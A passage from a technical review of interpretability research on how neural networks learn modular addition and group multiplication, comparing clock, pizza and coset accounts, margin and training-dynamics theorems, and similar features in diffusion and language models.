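The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. In a set of 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, every architecture learned frequencies that give exact cosets disproportionately often, which the paper calls strong evidence for the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91 showed no such bias. The paper also counts this result in favour of its account, because it suggests that prime and composite moduli lead to the same solution. Since the paper treats both results as support, its account doesn't predict whether networks will favour exact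 cosets.

The number of distinct positions on each circle may explain the difference. Modulo 66, frequencies 22 and 33 leave only 3 and 2 positions, and the networks used noticeably fewer neurons for them. Modulo 91, the exact cosets still leave 7 or 13 positions, so they offer less advantage.

### The neurons of one frequency as a shape

In a December 2025 paper, later presented at ICLR 2026, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a more direct case that clock and pizza are the same. They studied all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. Each pair $(a,b)$ gives one preactivation per neuron, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point. Modulo 59, this gives 3,481 points, and they examined the shape these points form.

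For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases, which set where each wave peaks. If every neuron's two waves have the same phase, two coordinates are enough, and they are those of the pizza's sum of two points on a circle. The points then fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the points need four coordinates:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb).$$

These form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for each input. Adding the matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

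To produce the answer, the network has to get from either shape to a circle of sums. Starting from a torus with coordinates $(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$, the map is

$$(x_1x_3-x_2x_4,\ x_1x_4+x_2x_3)=(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)).$$

These are the angle-addition identities again. The researchers hypothesize that all the architectures approximate this map and differ only in the shapes of their intermediate representations.

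This is a weak form of agreement. The map is modular addition written in coordinates, so any network that represents its inputs on circles and its answers on a circle must approximate it. The measurements of the intermediate shapes are more informative.

The researchers examined one frequency from each of Zhong and colleagues' two published models. In both models, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the preactivations, and the points formed a disc. Model B was Zhong and colleagues' original example of a clock, and nobody had reported a pizza disc in it before. Its neurons for that frequency also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a pizza from a clock.

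### Comparing hundreds of networks

One frequency in one clock network might be unrepresentative, so the researchers also compared many networks from four architectures: the transformers with constant attention, those with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. The appendices give 703 networks of each kind, although the results section reads as if 703 were the total.

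For each neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that produced its largest activation. If its two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal $a=b$. They then compared the distributions of these pairs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical:

| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant attention and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
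| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Adding MLP and ordinary attention | 0.124 |
| Concatenating MLP and ordinary attention | 0.172 |
| Concatenating MLP and constant attention | 0.199 |
| Adding MLP and concatenating MLP | 0.289 |

The two transformers are the most similar pair, though the difference between them is still statistically significant. The concatenating MLP differs most from the others because its neurons' phases spread over the whole torus.

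The researchers checked the shapes with Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 seeds of each architecture with one, two and three layers. The first-layer representations were mostly discs in the adding MLPs and both kinds of transformer, and tori in the concatenating MLPs. Later layers formed discs or circles. The method also classified some logits as discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

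These results further weaken the division of labour that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2023, which already fitted the original clock network poorly. If attention did all the multiplying in a clock, the first-layer preactivations would form a circle, with each point's position set by the sum of the inputs, instead of a disc.

But the transformers aren't interchangeable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two metrics from 2023, using all 205,379 triples $(a,b,c)$ for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. Networks with ordinary attention scored across a wide range, and neither metric always separated them from networks with constant attention, but the discrepancy between the two groups was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. The researchers call the second figure a "very strong difference" in their table, yet they describe the two kinds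 of transformer as very close under all metrics in the text beside it.

The researchers also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine a simple neuron's waves with a wave in $a+b$. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. So attention does some multiplying, but usually not enough to implement the full clock algorithm.

They go further and say that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem about discs and tori can't support this, because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products, and so excludes the clock. The claim has to rest on the measurements, which come from networks trained with much weaker weight decay than in 2023, plus one frequency of Model B. Since Zhong and colleagues found that training conditions affect which algorithm appears, repeating the phase measurements across their original range of settings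 would be a better test.

### One algorithm or two?

Both sides accept that the networks' logits and intermediate steps can differ in the ways the 2023 metrics measure, but they disagree about whether these differences make clock and pizza separate algorithms. Zhong and colleagues look at how a circuit combines two points at one frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network. Under that definition, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out one step of the same algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

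This definition is reasonable, but the algorithm it picks out may be too general. A pure wave of any frequency is positive on one unbroken run of its circle, and the definition of an approximate coset allows runs of any length. Saying that neurons fire on approximate cosets therefore adds nothing to saying that they are waves of a single frequency. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem on this point, and say this is why they worked so hard to show that the neurons are sinusoidal.

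A simple neuron also narrows down the answer less than a coset neuron does. When $a=s_A$, its first wave is at its maximum of 1. The second wave can't go below −1, so the preactivation is never negative, whatever $b$ is. With an odd modulus it is never zero either, so the neuron fires for every possible answer. In the $S_5$ networks that Stander and colleagues studied, a coset neuron that fires rules out a whole coset. The approximate version works only through the combined effect of many neurons, so the two kinds of circuit are less alike than their shared name suggests.

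The best reply is that the account does more than rename waves. It predicts that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically, and it covers networks with up to four layers, which earlier explanations mostly did not address. The experiments on deep networks are an advance, but the logarithmic prediction is less distinctive. It follows from adding up cosines at random frequencies, which the clock also does, and the calculation doesn't require approximate cosets.

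The account also doesn't explain the disputed step, which is how ReLU neurons turn a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ into a wave in $a+b$. Yip and colleagues derived an integral that explains this for pizza networks. If most clock networks start from the same disc, a similar calculation should explain much of what they do, and that would be a stronger reason to consider clock and pizza the same algorithm.

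### The networks that were left out in 2023

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that didn't look circular, and they set these aside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* attributes the non-circular shapes to differences in frequency. Two principal components of an embedding, plotted against each other, formed a circle if they had the same frequency and a looping Lissajous curve if they didn't. According to the paper, this settles all the open problems about non-circular embeddings.

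Their explanation is probably right for many of these networks, but the example doesn't prove it. It comes from one network trained modulo 91, in which each component seems to have a single clear frequency. That network would probably have passed the 2023 circularity test, which checked for this. The networks that failed the test must have had components that mixed frequencies or weren't waves at all.

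The large experiments on neurons are better evidence, because the researchers didn't select networks by the shape of their embeddings. If most of the excluded networks had used something other than waves, similar networks should have shown up in them as poor fits. Nobody has reported checking how many of the excluded networks add on circles.

### Other groups

The 2025 paper conjectures that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate coset circuits. Researchers from the same team have since tested the conjecture on two families of non-cyclic groups.

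The groups closest to modular addition are the elementary $p$-groups, whose elements are lists of numbers added separately modulo a prime $p$. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* that networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The neurons activate only on coset structures, and each cluster of neurons forms a torus. The order of the inputs doesn't matter in these groups, so they are a fairly easy test.

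Dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of a polygon, are harder because the order of multiplication matters. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found that the preactivations of MLPs concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, presented at ICML 2026, extends the claim to transformers and reports that the number of learned representations again grows only logarithmically. It describes each representation as a Cayley graph, which links group elements that differ by a chosen step. Another abstract, listed by the Quebec AI institute Mila, proposes a more general description using Schreier coset graphs, which link cosets instead of elements.

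These results extend the pattern beyond cyclic groups, but the approximate-coset criterion can still be too permissive there. In the circuit of Wu and colleagues, neurons have input weights of the form $u\cdot\rho(a)\,q$. For the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, this function is exactly constant on the cosets of a two-element subgroup if $u$ lies along one of the polygon's 59 mirror lines. These lines are only about 3 degrees apart, so every $u$ is within about 1.5 degrees of one. Any neuron of this form will therefore be nearly constant on cosets, whether or not training favoured that.

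Groups with few, widely spaced vectors, such as $S_5$, don't have this problem, because a random direction usually isn't close to one that gives cosets. The coset evidence from $S_5$ therefore supports the conjecture more strongly than results on large polygons do, even though the conjecture was meant to extend that evidence.

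## Why training yields these features, and which of them are left to chance

The accounts so far describe trained networks. They don't explain why training leads to waves and irreps, when many other weights would also get every answer right, or why one network uses frequency 14 and another uses 8. Theorists have largely answered the first question for networks with a single layer of neurons. As for the second, the frequency depends on the random starting weights, and in some cases theorists can now use those weights to predict it.

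### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition. The network has no attention and no embedding, and its neurons square their preactivations instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency and three phases. Its weights for the inputs $a$ and $b$ and the answer $c$ are

$$\cos(wa+\phi_a),\qquad \cos(wb+\phi_b),\qquad \cos(wc+\phi_a+\phi_b).$$

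The neuron adds the first two and squares the sum, which gives

$$1+\tfrac12\cos(2wa+2\phi_a)+\tfrac12\cos(2wb+2\phi_b)+\cos(w(a+b)+\phi_a+\phi_b)+\cos(w(a-b)+\phi_a-\phi_b).$$

Multiplying this by the output weight produces the term $\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))$, in which the phases cancel. All the other terms keep some mixture of $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$, so they average out if the phases vary at random from neuron to neuron. With every frequency present, the remaining cosines add up to a high score for the right answer and the same low score for every other answer.

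The averaging is never perfect, so accuracy improves with width. Trained networks reach 100 per cent accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because training can tune the phases instead of leaving them random.

Gromov also trained such networks modulo 97, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. They learned periodic weights, and the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases. These networks grokked without regularisation, which Nanda and Lieberum had argued was necessary. Weight decay and better optimisers only sped up grokking and reduced the amount of data it needed. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later reported periodic weights in a network of 5,000 neurons that adds four numbers modulo 11.

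Gromov's networks used all the frequencies. His loss function may have encouraged this, because it measures the squared distance from a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, and that target contains every frequency equally.

### The largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why training favors waves. A network's margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer, measured on the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin, so networks should be compared at the same total weight size. With a very weak penalty on weight size, the network with the lowest loss also has the largest margin for its total weight size.

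For a prime modulus $p$, their theorem covers networks of Gromov's kind that have at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and are trained on every input pair. In any such network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and obeys Gromov's phase rule, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The single frequency comes from a product of three strengths. On average, a neuron contributes to the margin in proportion to

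$$\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the Fourier transforms of its weights for $a$, $b$ and $c$. If a neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35. The two products add up to only 0.71 of what one frequency would give.

Every frequency appears because the largest margin requires all the wrong answers to tie. Only an equal mixture of all the waves achieves this.

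Morwani and colleagues confirmed the predictions in networks trained with the theorem's penalty. They also trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay, a setting the theorem doesn't cover. In those networks, a typical neuron had about 90 per cent of its strength at one frequency.

A second theorem extends the result to groups whose irreps can all be written with real numbers, if their characters meet a further condition. Each neuron then uses one irrep, and every nontrivial irrep appears. The condition holds for permutation groups up to $S_5$. If the condition fails, each neuron still uses one irrep, but some irreps may be missing.

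### Why a handful of frequencies is no contradiction

The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only 5 of the 56 frequencies. Its 512 neurons met the theorem's minimum of 448, but it broke most of the other assumptions because it had ReLU neurons, attention and a trainable embedding, and learned from 30 per cent of the pairs with ordinary weight decay. For $S_5$, the theorem needs 1,190 neurons, but the attention-free networks of Chughtai and colleagues had only 128.

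The type of penalty may matter most. The theorem's penalty cubes the size of each neuron's weights before adding them up. A squaring neuron's effect on the logits also grows with the cube of its size, so this penalty doesn't favour a few large neurons over many small ones. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its effect by eight but its penalty by only four, which favours a few large neurons.

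A trainable embedding could have the same effect in a ReLU network. Without one, a frequency's strength in the logits is a product of two layers of weights, and under weight decay its cheapest cost is proportional to that strength $g$. With an embedding there are three layers, and the cost is proportional to $g^{2/3}$. Strength then comes at a discount if it is concentrated in few frequencies. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter modulo 113. It gives the cost of a lead of 1 when all the frequencies in use are equally strong (each row has its own units):

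| | All 56 frequencies | The main network's five |
|---|---|---|
| No trainable embedding | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| Trainable embedding | 3.80 | 2.78 |

Without an embedding, using all the frequencies has about half the weight-decay penalty of using the five, but with an embedding, using the five has the smaller penalty. This would fit the unexplained drop in the number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues saw when they added a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, since a second hidden layer also adds a third factor to the product. The calculation ignores attention and assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest penalty, so this explanation is a conjecture. Replacing weight decay with a penalty that removes the five frequencies' advantage would test it.

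### How one frequency wins in each neuron

A margin theorem describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from February 2026, studies the training process. Its main network has 512 ReLU neurons, no attention, and the same input weights for both numbers, and it trains on all 529 pairs modulo 23. The proofs instead use squaring neurons with very small starting weights.

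Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, a neuron has an input strength $\alpha$, an output strength $\beta$ and a misalignment $D$. The misalignment is the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase, the doubling that Yip and colleagues had found in pizza networks. While the weights are small, these three quantities change at the rates

$$\dot\alpha\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D\approx -p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

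No other frequency or neuron appears in these equations, so each frequency grows independently. A frequency grows faster when its phases are better aligned, and in the cases studied, the phases align faster as it grows. A frequency that starts more than a quarter-turn out of alignment shrinks at first, so another frequency usually outgrows it.

Small head starts become decisive because growth accelerates. In the simplest case, with the phases aligned and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a fixed ratio, a frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to its square. If one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the weaker one has grown tenfold.

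The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and alignment. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. He and colleagues, largely the same team, later proved for some commutative groups that if all phases start aligned, the strongest frequency wins. In a real random start, both strength and alignment vary, and the evidence for that case comes from simulations.

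Squaring neurons also race against each other. In practice, a few well-aligned ones outgrow the rest and training becomes unstable, so the theory is cleanest for a network that trains badly. ReLU networks train reliably but leak into other frequencies. A neuron that started with only frequency $k$ picked up weak waves at $3k$ and $5k$ in its input weights, and at $2k$ and $3k$ in its output weights. This supports the suspicion that the doubled frequencies in Chughtai and colleagues' cyclic networks were by-products. (The paper's own proposition allows only odd multiples in the output weights, which conflicts with the observed wave at $2k$.)

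The lottery also occurs when a network groks. The researchers trained a network on 75 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay. While it memorised them, one frequency was already becoming dominant in each neuron, but noise remained at the others. Test accuracy reached about 70 per cent at this stage, but only because the network gives $a+b$ and $b+a$ the same answer. It failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. Weight decay then removed the noise, as in the cleanup Nanda and colleagues had described, and accuracy on those pairs rose.

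### How the neurons vote

Once a squaring neuron has settled on a frequency, with input phase $\phi$, it adds this to the logit of answer $c$, up to a constant factor:

$$\cos^2\!\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c))+2\cos(wc+2\phi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on $\phi$ and cancel when the phases of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle. The factor in front is the square of the one in the pizza algorithm, so these neurons are also weak when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite.

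With every frequency equally represented, the total is proportional to

$$-1+\frac p2\,[c=a+b]+\frac p4\,[c=2a]+\frac p4\,[c=2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the right answer, 13, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 20, which are twice the inputs, score 4.75, and all others score −1. The network therefore gets every pair right despite two false peaks.

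The false peaks appear because both inputs share the same weights. In Gromov's network the two inputs have separate phases, so the terms that cause the peaks average out. He and colleagues also give the formula with false peaks for networks with separate, independent phases, but the same averaging should remove the peaks there.

The researchers also measured how much the variety of frequencies helps, using 128 neurons of fixed strength whose weights they set by hand:

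| Frequencies used, modulo 23 | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Because every neuron has the same fixed strength, this comparison gives no advantage to concentrating on a few frequencies. The result agrees with the margin theorem, but it doesn't show that a transformer would benefit from using every frequency.

### From modular addition to any finite group

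In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite group. They trained a network of squaring neurons, with separate weights for the left and right inputs, on the group's whole multiplication table. In the first stage of training, they kept the logits small and fixed the length of each neuron's weight vectors, so that only the directions changed. In the second, they froze the directions and let the strengths grow.

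In the first stage, each neuron climbs an energy that generalises the triple product from the margin theorem:

$$\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat w[\rho]^{*}\,\hat v[\rho]\,\hat u[\rho]\big).$$

The sum runs over the nontrivial irreps, $d_\rho$ is the size of the irrep's matrices, and the star means the conjugate transpose. The Fourier coefficients are now matrices. A neuron could in principle settle at many points, including mixtures of irreps. The proof shows that all of these points are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero, except those with a single irrep and rank-one coefficient matrices.

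| Result | Commutative groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron settles on one irrep, with rank-one matrices | Proved | Proved |
| Neurons spread evenly over the irreps | Proved for odd-sized groups | No; larger irreps won more often on $S_4$ |
| A very wide network gets every answer right | Proved for odd-sized groups | Observed |

The proofs for odd-sized groups also assume that both inputs share the same weights. They cover addition modulo 113 but not modulo 118.

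The main theorem also has a gap. It describes where unlimited training would end up under a simplified loss, which is accurate while the logits are small. The researchers prove that real training stays close to the simplified version for a limited time, but their bound on the difference grows with time, so it doesn't show that both end up in the same place. Their experiments suggest that the gap isn't serious. On a non-commutative group of 21 elements, each neuron settled on a single irrep, as predicted, and the network reached perfect accuracy.

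The preference for larger irreps is surprising because smaller ones can reach a higher energy. It again comes from the starting weights, since random weights put more strength into larger irreps. The preference is the opposite of the trend towards smaller irreps that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Morwani and colleagues also found more neurons for larger irreps in their $S_5$ experiment, which used squaring neurons. The group alone therefore doesn't determine which irreps networks favour.

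### GCR, cosets or rho-sets?

For an irrep with real matrices, the theorem's formulas reduce, up to scale and sign, to the ones Wu and colleagues found for a neuron's input weights $L$ and $R$ and output weights $U$, such as $L(a)=u\cdot\rho(a)\,q$. But the theorem doesn't require $u$ and $v$ to belong to a rho-set, or all the neurons to share one $q$.

The neurons don't have to track cosets either. $L$ is constant on cosets only if some group element other than the identity leaves $u$ unchanged, and for a faithful irrep this almost never happens when $u$ points in a random direction.

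The network as a whole looks more like GCR. Squaring $L+R$ produces the product $2LR$. Nothing in the idealised set-up favours one direction over another, so in a wide network $u$, $v$ and $q$ should be spread evenly. The unwanted terms then cancel, and the average of $L(a)R(b)U(c)$ is

$$\frac{1}{d_\rho^3}\,\chi(abc^{-1}),$$

which is GCR's score. No neuron multiplies two matrices. Each multiplies two numbers, and the average over many neurons gives the trace of the matrix product.

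If this reasoning is right, the task doesn't force networks to use cosets. The vectors in Wu and colleagues' $S_5$ networks did cluster into rho-sets, but those networks had only 128 ReLU neurons and trained on part of the multiplication table. Checking for clusters in wide squaring networks trained on $S_5$ would show whether those conditions caused the clustering.

### What the random start decides

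Within their assumptions, these proofs explain weak universality. From almost every random start, training produces neurons from the same family, each with a single frequency or irrep and a fixed relation between its input and output weights. Chance determines each neuron's frequency or irrep and its phase.

A wide network without an embedding has enough neurons for every frequency to appear, so this randomness mainly affects which neurons carry each frequency. Any two such networks contain the same frequencies, so strong universality holds for them if frequencies count as the features.

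In the transformers, by contrast, the neurons can't have settled on their frequencies independently. If each of 512 neurons had done so, with 56 frequencies available, the chance of even one going unused would be about 0.5 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' main network left 51 unused. The dependence most likely comes from the embedding that the neurons share, since a neuron can only use frequencies that the embedding supplies. The existing proofs assume one-hot inputs that go straight to the neurons, so they don't show how a network with an embedding settles on its few frequencies.

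For $S_5$, the irreps a network learns vary by chance, but some appeared much more often than others across Chughtai and colleagues' 50 seeds. Jeong and colleagues showed that the initial embedding can change these odds, and the nonlinearity and the width plausibly can too.

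## What carries over to other architectures and to language models

The networks described so far are convenient to study because they receive each number as a separate symbol, score every possible answer, and do nothing else. Researchers have since looked for the same waves in a model that draws its answers and in language models that learned to add from ordinary text.

### Modular addition with pictures

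A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to add modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum, which a separate image classifier then read. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs, and kept $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ on the same side of the split so that the model couldn't succeed by swapping its inputs.

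In the simplest version, each letter always had the same picture. The model grokked, and its attention concentrated on four of the 11 possible frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9).

To see how it combined the waves, the researchers looked at the neurons' preactivations. They placed the correct answer's picture in the result slot to find the directions that track the answer, and then measured how those directions depend on $a$ and $b$. For the cosine at frequency 1, they found

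$$138{,}910\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-139{,}849\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

which is very nearly a multiple of the angle-addition identity. Across the four frequencies, the predicted products explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance. At the other seven they explained at most 1 per cent, so the method doesn't find the identity everywhere it looks.

These products appear before the neurons apply their nonlinearity, so attention almost certainly forms them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured phases in transformers and found that most had preactivations that were mainly plain sums, so this model is closer to the textbook clock than most of theirs. It may be a counterexample to their claim that the clock doesn't occur naturally. However, in their main analysis, Kim and colleagues don't compare the clock with the pizza or delete any frequencies, so there is less evidence that the model relies on these waves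 than there was for the original clock network.

The diffusion model also differs from the toy network at its input and output. A network with one-hot inputs can store waves directly in its embedding, but the diffusion model's embedded pictures don't yet show the four frequencies. At the output, the toy network's logits are sums of cosines. In the diffusion model, the nonlinearity spreads the signal over many frequencies, and the last layer's output, which becomes pixels, no longer shows distinct ones. The clock's final scoring step therefore has no obvious counterpart.

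With 256 different pictures per letter, the same architecture failed to grok, and making it wider didn't help. It grokked after a layer of neurons was added before attention, and this layer grouped pictures of the same letter together. The model then used five frequencies and drew the right letter 94 per cent of the time. However, the evaluation set is described as covering all 529 pairs of numbers, so this figure seems to include sums from training as well as new ones.

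This version draws its answer in 50 steps and seems to do the arithmetic early. When the researchers interrupted the process and inserted a partly noisy picture of a wrong answer, the model could correct it in the early steps but never did from about step 20 onward. Over the same period, the preactivations became less concentrated on a few frequencies. The point where this loss of concentration accelerated most predicted when correction would fail ($R^2 = 0.84$ across several moduli and two sets of characters). Kim and colleagues call this a strict division into arithmetic and then visual refinement, although the loss of concentration is gradual.

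### Ordinary addition in language models

Unlike in modular addition, the sums in ordinary addition don't wrap around, so a model has to track their size, and text presents the numbers in base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the sums right, respectively.

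The researchers fitted a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, to each model's internal vectors for numbers. Position along the line increases with the number, while the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for instance, 27 is at 0.7 of a turn and 35 is at 0.5. Adding these gives 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the last digit of the sum is 2. On the circle of period 100, 0.27 and 0.35 add to 0.62 of a turn, which corresponds to 62.

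All four periods divide 100, so the circles put 62 and 162 in the same place. A model needs something else, such as the line, to tell them apart.

Nothing in addition modulo 113 favours one frequency over another, but base 10 makes periods of 2, 5 and 10 useful to a language model. Models that share these periods may agree because they share a number system. The researchers' choices also matter, since they included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

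To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem $a'+b$ and replaced the vector for $a'$ with the fitted helix for $a$. They then measured how much the logit for the answer to $a+b$ rose, and compared this with the rise from inserting the real vector for $a$. They repeated the test on other tasks and with three alternatives to the helix, which were principal components, a polynomial, and the circles without the line. The circles alone did slightly worse than the helix on every task in the table, which leaves them out. It gives each fit's effect as a share of the real vector's, using the best layer for each:

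| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| $a\times1.5$ | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 68% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, a helix with nine adjustable directions does better than the nine directions in which the vectors vary most (their top principal components). A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and deleting the helix hurt the model about as much as deleting the whole vector. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses these features to add. On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, so the vectors probably contain other useful structure.

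The researchers then traced how GPT-J computes the sum across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the right answer's logit. Patching in 20 of the 448 attention heads recovered 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching in all of them. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems. Replacing those neurons' preactivations with fitted waves kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

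Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, but they infer this from the circular features. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only hypothesise that it uses the angle-addition identities. A helix for $a+b$ would appear under any method that finds the combined angle, including the pizza algorithm. In GPT-J, the neurons do most of the combining, which Zhong and colleagues associated with the pizza algorithm. Llama's neuron layers, unlike GPT-J's, multiply pairs of computed values, so they could directly form the products in the angle-addition identities.

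Adding numbers whose last digits differ by 5 could be a test for the pizza algorithm, but success wouldn't rule the algorithm out. It can't add these digits using the circle of period 10 alone, because they are exactly opposite each other on that circle. But the circle of period 5 has twice the frequency and could serve as a partner circle.

Other studies describe different mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who studied some of the same models, argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons instead of a definite algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a reader's review of the paper, they found "lookup table" features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other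 in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Features like these don't show that the model uses a clock, and Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens in the model.

A lookup table is more plausible here than in the toy networks because there are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits to memorise, compared with 12,769 pairs modulo 113. Table-like features may also differ less from waves than they seem to, since the simple neurons of McCracken and colleagues also peak at one pair of numbers and favour its sum, though less selectively. A model could therefore contain both circular number vectors and features that look like table entries.

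### Agreement up to a rotation

Language models trained from different seeds can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation. If so, one could fit a single rotation matrix and use one network's features to describe another.

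The tests use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries in a dictionary of features. McCann trained a dictionary on one network and applied it to another trained from a different seed. He did this with a two-layer transformer that tracks matching brackets (104,448 parameters) and with nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

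| Quantity measured on the second network | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of feature activity, before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Mean correlation of feature activity, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Before rotation, the dictionary did worse than always guessing the average vector (its explained variance was negative) at every internal site of the bracket model and at most internal sites of Pythia. The fitted rotations looked like random ones.

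The recovery in the first row does not by itself show that individual features match. In the bracket model, the same dictionary explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the network's vectors. A rotation that roughly matches the overall spread of two sets of vectors could restore most of the score without matching any individual features. Feature activity is a better test, and it recovers only partly. In Pythia, between 15 and 51 per cent of features reached a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, depending on the layer.

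Separately trained dictionaries for different Pythia seeds matched closely even without rotation, with an average best-match similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is also hard to reconcile with random rotations, since randomly rotated dictionaries of this size in 512 dimensions should have best matches below 0.2. The dictionaries matched possibly because they started from the same random values and moved little during training.

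The proposal also fails some of its own tests. In the bracket models, the weights still differed far too much after alignment. The effects of removing a component from one network correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the target of 0.99 set in advance. According to the abstract, rotation also transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, but the reported experiments apply them unrotated. McCann acknowledges that models with more than 10 billion parameters remain untested.

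Networks trained on modular addition are a simple counterexample to the general claim. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 113 inputs, so no rotation can align one network's circle at frequency 14 with another's at frequency 8 unless the numbers are also relabelled. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues first analysed have different sets of key frequencies, so their number embeddings aren't rotations of each other, even though the networks solve the same task.

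### Several explanations for one network

Comparing the algorithms of two networks assumes that each network has one correct explanation. In the dispute over GCR and cosets, two research groups explained the same kind of network differently. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is, using networks small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively.

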